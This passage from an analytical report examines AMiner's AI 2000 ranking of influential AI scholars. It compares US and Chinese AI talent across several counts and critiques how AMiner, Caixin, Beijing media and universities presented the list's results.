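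One reason is that some counts are more selective than others, and the US tends to do best in the most selective ones. It had the most papers among the 100 most cited in 2024, but China was well ahead in citations to all AI papers. MacroPolo found the same pattern among researchers in 2022, with an especially large US lead in the top 2%. This helps explain why the US had a much bigger lead in AI 2000 that year than in the NeurIPS data, even though both assigned researchers to countries by workplace. A doctoral student with one accepted paper counts as much in the NeurIPS data as a Turing Award winner, but would rarely have enough citations to appear on AI 2000.

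The 2025 NeurIPS data also cover only one year's authors, while the 2026 AI 2000 list covers ten years and leans towards the older ones. China could therefore lead in the NeurIPS data and still be behind in AI 2000. China's share of AI 2000 should keep growing for several years if its recent papers attract as many citations as the American ones, which conference acceptance alone does not guarantee.

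The largest differences come from counting people by origin instead of workplace. Of the NeurIPS 2025 authors, 57% earned their first degree in China, but about 41% worked there. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites an analysis by *The Economist* in which half of the researchers presenting at the same conference had begun their careers in China. Neither the 57% nor the half measures how many of them work for Chinese institutions today.

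Many Chinese researchers who moved to the US have stayed. Of 100 top Chinese researchers at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still doing research at US universities or companies, according to a Carnegie study reported in The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). But more of those who study in China now stay there. The Carnegie Endowment found that 69% of NeurIPS authors with a first degree from China worked in China in 2025, up from 57% in 2022.

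Of the 217 leading researchers in the US that CSET studied, 70% were born or educated abroad, including 50 from China and nine from Taiwan, who together make up 27% of the 217. In 2022, Chinese-origin scholars also held about 27% of the US places on AI 2000. The two definitions differ somewhat, but the similar shares suggest that AMiner's method of identifying Chinese-origin scholars gives reasonable results, at least for the US. CSET did not study other countries, so its figures cannot confirm that the US leads.

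Broad headcounts are even harder to compare. Stanford HAI says the US has more AI talent than any other country, but the data it uses, from the company Zeki, leave out China and so cannot show whether the US has more than China. Zeki identified 220,520 authors and inventors in the US. Another company, Digital Science, counts 14,000 active AI researchers in the US and 51,000 in China, as the Chinese news site ifeng reported in November 2026. Zeki's US figure is almost 16 times Digital Science's.

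## How the press and universities reported the lists

Many published accounts of AI 2000 come from AMiner itself or from the employers of people on the list. Journalists have also cited the results. In 2023, the Chinese business outlet Caixin used the list to show how far China was behind the United States. In 2026, a Beijing newspaper used it to show that China ranked first in papers rather than scholars.

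### AMiner's own publicity, 2020 and 2021

AMiner published an English announcement of the first list on 23 March 2020 through PR Newswire, a paid press-release service. The headline mentioned no countries. In the announcement, AMiner said that it provided "data support" to the list, which made the list sound like someone else's project.

After reporting the American lead, AMiner stressed how much the US and China worked together. It counted 1,059 joint papers, or 28.93% of "total collaborative publication". That percentage implies about 3,660 collaborative papers in all, less than 3% of the papers behind the list. This seems far too low to cover all the international work in these venues, and AMiner did not explain which papers it counted.

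Much of the rest of the release was about women. AMiner gave their share of the list as both 9% and 9.8%, apparently because it divided the same 179 women by 2,000 places in one sentence and by the number of people in another. It also said that women made up 12.5% of Tsinghua's listed scholars, compared with 10.5% of Stanford's. Tsinghua had only 24 people on the list, so its 12.5% was three women, and with two it would have been behind Stanford.

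At least one website, Content Engine, reposted the whole release without adding any reporting. The text refers to "Yoshua Benjio, the Turning Award winner", meaning Yoshua Bengio and the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing.

The next year's announcement went out on 18 May through ACN Newswire, another distribution service. Although China had about a fifth as many places on the list as the US, and Germany about a twelfth, the US was "Closely Followed by China and Germany" in the headline of AMiner's *The Release of 2021 AI Most Influential Scholar (2000 Scholars) Annual List* (2021).

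AMiner contradicted the headline in the last paragraph before its closing notes, writing that China "still lags far behind the US" and needed to build up its pool of AI talent. The headline may be a poor translation, since Chinese news reports often use a phrase meaning "following close behind" for whoever comes next in a ranking, however large the gap. Tsinghua University's *人工智能全球2000位最具影响力学者报告* (2021), the Chinese report published a month earlier, does not include the headline's claim in its summary of main points. According to that summary, the number of US scholars had fallen but was still the highest in the world.

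Two of AMiner's statements about institutions in the 2021 release are also misleading. AMiner wrote that companies such as Google and Microsoft had more listed scholars than universities did. That was true of those two companies, but universities made up most of the top 20 that year. It described Tsinghua as the only Chinese institution that could "rival" the companies, though Tsinghua had less than half as many places as Microsoft and less than a third as many as Google.

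### Caixin and the gap with the US

On 15 April 2023, Caixin reported in *China Has Only a Fraction of the U.S.’ Top AI Research Talent* that China had about one-fifth as many top AI researchers as the US. The headline was almost the opposite of AMiner's from two years before. The article used the 2022 list, which was by then nearly 15 months old.

The comparison between the US and China came from AMiner itself. The first section heading in its 2022 report puts the US total at five times China's. In the second, AMiner reported that China's total had grown by 4.5% while the US total had fallen by 1.5%. China's growth was actually 4.0%, from 223 places to 232. Caixin led with the size of the gap instead of the recent change.

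Caixin also drew a contrast with China's wider workforce, noting that the country had nearly 1 million people qualified to work in AI and related industries. The two figures are compatible, since a country can easily have a large workforce and few highly cited researchers, and neither figure is enough to judge a country by on its own.

The headline is accurate for AI 2000, with one small slip. Caixin described places as researchers, which probably makes little difference to the ratio.

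A different definition of "top" would have changed the story much more. Judging by authors sampled from the 2022 NeurIPS conference, China had 58% as many top researchers as the US, almost three times the proportion Caixin reported. The US led in both counts, but "only a fraction" describes ten years of citations much better than it describes who was getting papers into a leading conference in 2022.

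### Reporting on Beijing in 2026

Beijing's local media used AI 2000 to promote the city in June 2026. On 23 June, *Beijing Youth Daily* published an article on how Beijing was building itself into the "first city of AI". The article listed the city's advantages, including 148 scholars on AMiner's list (more than 40% of the national total), 2,500 core AI companies and an industry worth over 450 billion yuan. The media outlet Qianxian had cited the same count of 148 scholars nine days earlier.

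Neither article specified which edition the number came from. If 148 is more than 40% of China's total, that total must be below 370, but Chinese-origin scholars working in China held 392 places on the 2025 list alone. The 148 must therefore either count people instead of places or come from an earlier edition.

Both articles also reported that Beijing ranked second among the world's most innovative AI cities. AMiner publishes a city ranking with the same name, so this result probably does not independently support the scholar count. Qianxian's article praised Zhipu, the company now behind AMiner, as a successful Beijing firm and said its GLM-5.1 model ranked third in the world on a leading coding test. It did not mention Zhipu's connection to the list of scholars.

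*Beijing Daily* covered the 2026 edition on 28 July, in the article that CNR republished. The headline was about Beijing having more AI scholars than anywhere else in China, and the article opened with China ranking first for papers over a full ten-year window. Both claims fit AMiner's figures.

Worldwide output in AMiner's chosen venues more than tripled over the decade, from 14,737 papers a year. In 2025, China alone published more papers in these venues than the whole world had at the start of the period.

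But AI 2000 is meant to identify the most influential scholars, which is different from counting papers. The newspaper gave no US total for scholars, so readers could not tell that the US probably still had more places. It reported that Beijing was ahead of other Chinese cities but did not compare it with places outside China, such as the San Francisco area or London.

Like Caixin before it, *Beijing Daily* took its figures from AMiner's report, but it chose different ones. Caixin compared China with the US by number of scholars, where the US had a large lead. *Beijing Daily* compared countries by their papers and used the scholar figures only to compare places within China.

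### Other news and policy uses

Much of the available information about the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions comes from universities. The Shanghai research centre's 2024 brief on the city's AI talent, which relied on AMiner's data but not on a full annual list, is some evidence of policy use.

Some of the most prominent recent reporting on AI talent has relied on a different count. In September 2026, The Information, an American technology news site, reported that China had overtaken the US, based on the Carnegie Endowment's study of NeurIPS authors. This does not mean that China had overtaken the US on AI 2000.

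### What universities announced

In its 2020 release, AMiner wrote that leading universities recognised its lists for their "influence, credibility and professionalism", and named the University of California, Berkeley, Cornell, Duke and the National University of Singapore. It did not say what form this recognition took. University news pages treat a place on AI 2000 as an honour, but they often describe the list in AMiner's own words, so they are weak evidence that anyone has checked it.

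An Indiana University article by Bikoff (2020), published four weeks after AMiner's release, repeated AMiner's exact wording in saying that the list recognised "outstanding technical achievements with lasting contribution and impact". The article's original material was a quotation from an associate dean at the same school, who called the list prestigious and described the inclusion of four colleagues as a clear sign of the school's influence.

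Those four colleagues ranked 20th in security and privacy, 35th and 53rd in human–computer interaction, and 61st in information retrieval and recommendation. Bikoff gave these ranks correctly but described the list as a ranking of the most-cited scholars in artificial intelligence, following AMiner's broad use of the term. A reader could easily think that the security researcher had been ranked 20th for work on AI.

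A University of Technology Sydney headline in January 2024 announced that Chengqi Zhang ranked "#26" and Guodong Long "#38 world wide" on AMiner's list of influential AI scholars. Both ranks were in one subfield, classic AI, which AMiner also labels AAAI/IJCAI after two general AI conferences. Each of the 20 subfields has its own ranking, so every edition has about 20 scholars in 26th place.

UTS did name the subfield in the text below. It also reported that Zhang had more than 350 publications, over 29,000 citations and an h-index of 70. These are career totals from Google Scholar and do not determine AI 2000 ranks.

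The University of Hong Kong's wording was vaguer. *HKU-CDS Professors Named Among World’s Top Scholars* (2025), from the university's School of Computing and Data Science, listed seven professors with ranks between 36th and 85th. The headline did not mention subfields, but the article gave one beside each rank. It did not mention that all of these ranks earn an honorable mention rather than the main title.

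A month later, HKU Engineering announced the same seven people, along with two electrical engineers who ranked 24th and 29th in the Internet of Things. The two notices together name nine scholars, though adding their separate totals would give sixteen. Anyone using university announcements to estimate how well an institution did would need to check for repeated names.

The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's undated notice, *CSE Faculty and Alumni Recognized as AI 2000 Most Influential Scholars*, separates the two scholars with top-ten titles from the four with honorable mentions and gives a subfield for every rank. It lists Qiang Yang first in classic AI, which shows that these were the 2020 results. It also includes a former doctoral student, Jie Yin, who ranked 78th in classic AI. A university that celebrates its alumni may be claiming scholars whose rankings count for their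 current employers.

The University of California, Santa Barbara described William Wang's 2022 honorable mention in natural language processing as an "award" and did not give his rank. AMiner encouraged the term by calling the project the "Most Influential Scholar Award" in its own reports.

UCSB also called the award a "global GOTO Ranking". In computer science, GOTO is a label for rankings based on good, open data and a transparent, objective process. AI 2000 only partly fits that description. AMiner publishes many of its rules, but the 2022 report gave no formula for co-authors' credit, so scholars could not have worked out their own scores.

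Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, wrongly called AI 2000 an "online e-magazine" that published an annual ranking in an undated press release titled *AI 2000*. Further down, it correctly described AMiner as the platform that produced the ranking. It also named the subfields correctly, listing Natalia and Gennady Andrienko third and fourth in visualization and Jens Lehmann fourth in knowledge engineering.

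The background figures in Fraunhofer IAIS's release appear to mix several editions. The institute wrote that the ranking covered 2011 to 2021, which does not match any edition. The release's totals of over 250,000 scientists and 140,000 papers match AMiner's 2020 release, but its ranks are probably not from 2020, because HKUST's Huamin Qu was third in visualization that year.

Fraunhofer's statement that about 170 of the listed scientists were in Europe is wrong for each of the first three editions. Germany and the UK alone had more than 180 places in each.

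HKU's notices about the 2025 edition differ on who produces the list. The computing school and the engineering faculty credited AMiner at Tsinghua University, while a separate HKU notice about Reynold Cheng credited the AMiner team at Z.ai. The difference matters for judging the list's independence, since Z.ai is a company that competes for the kind of researchers AMiner ranks.
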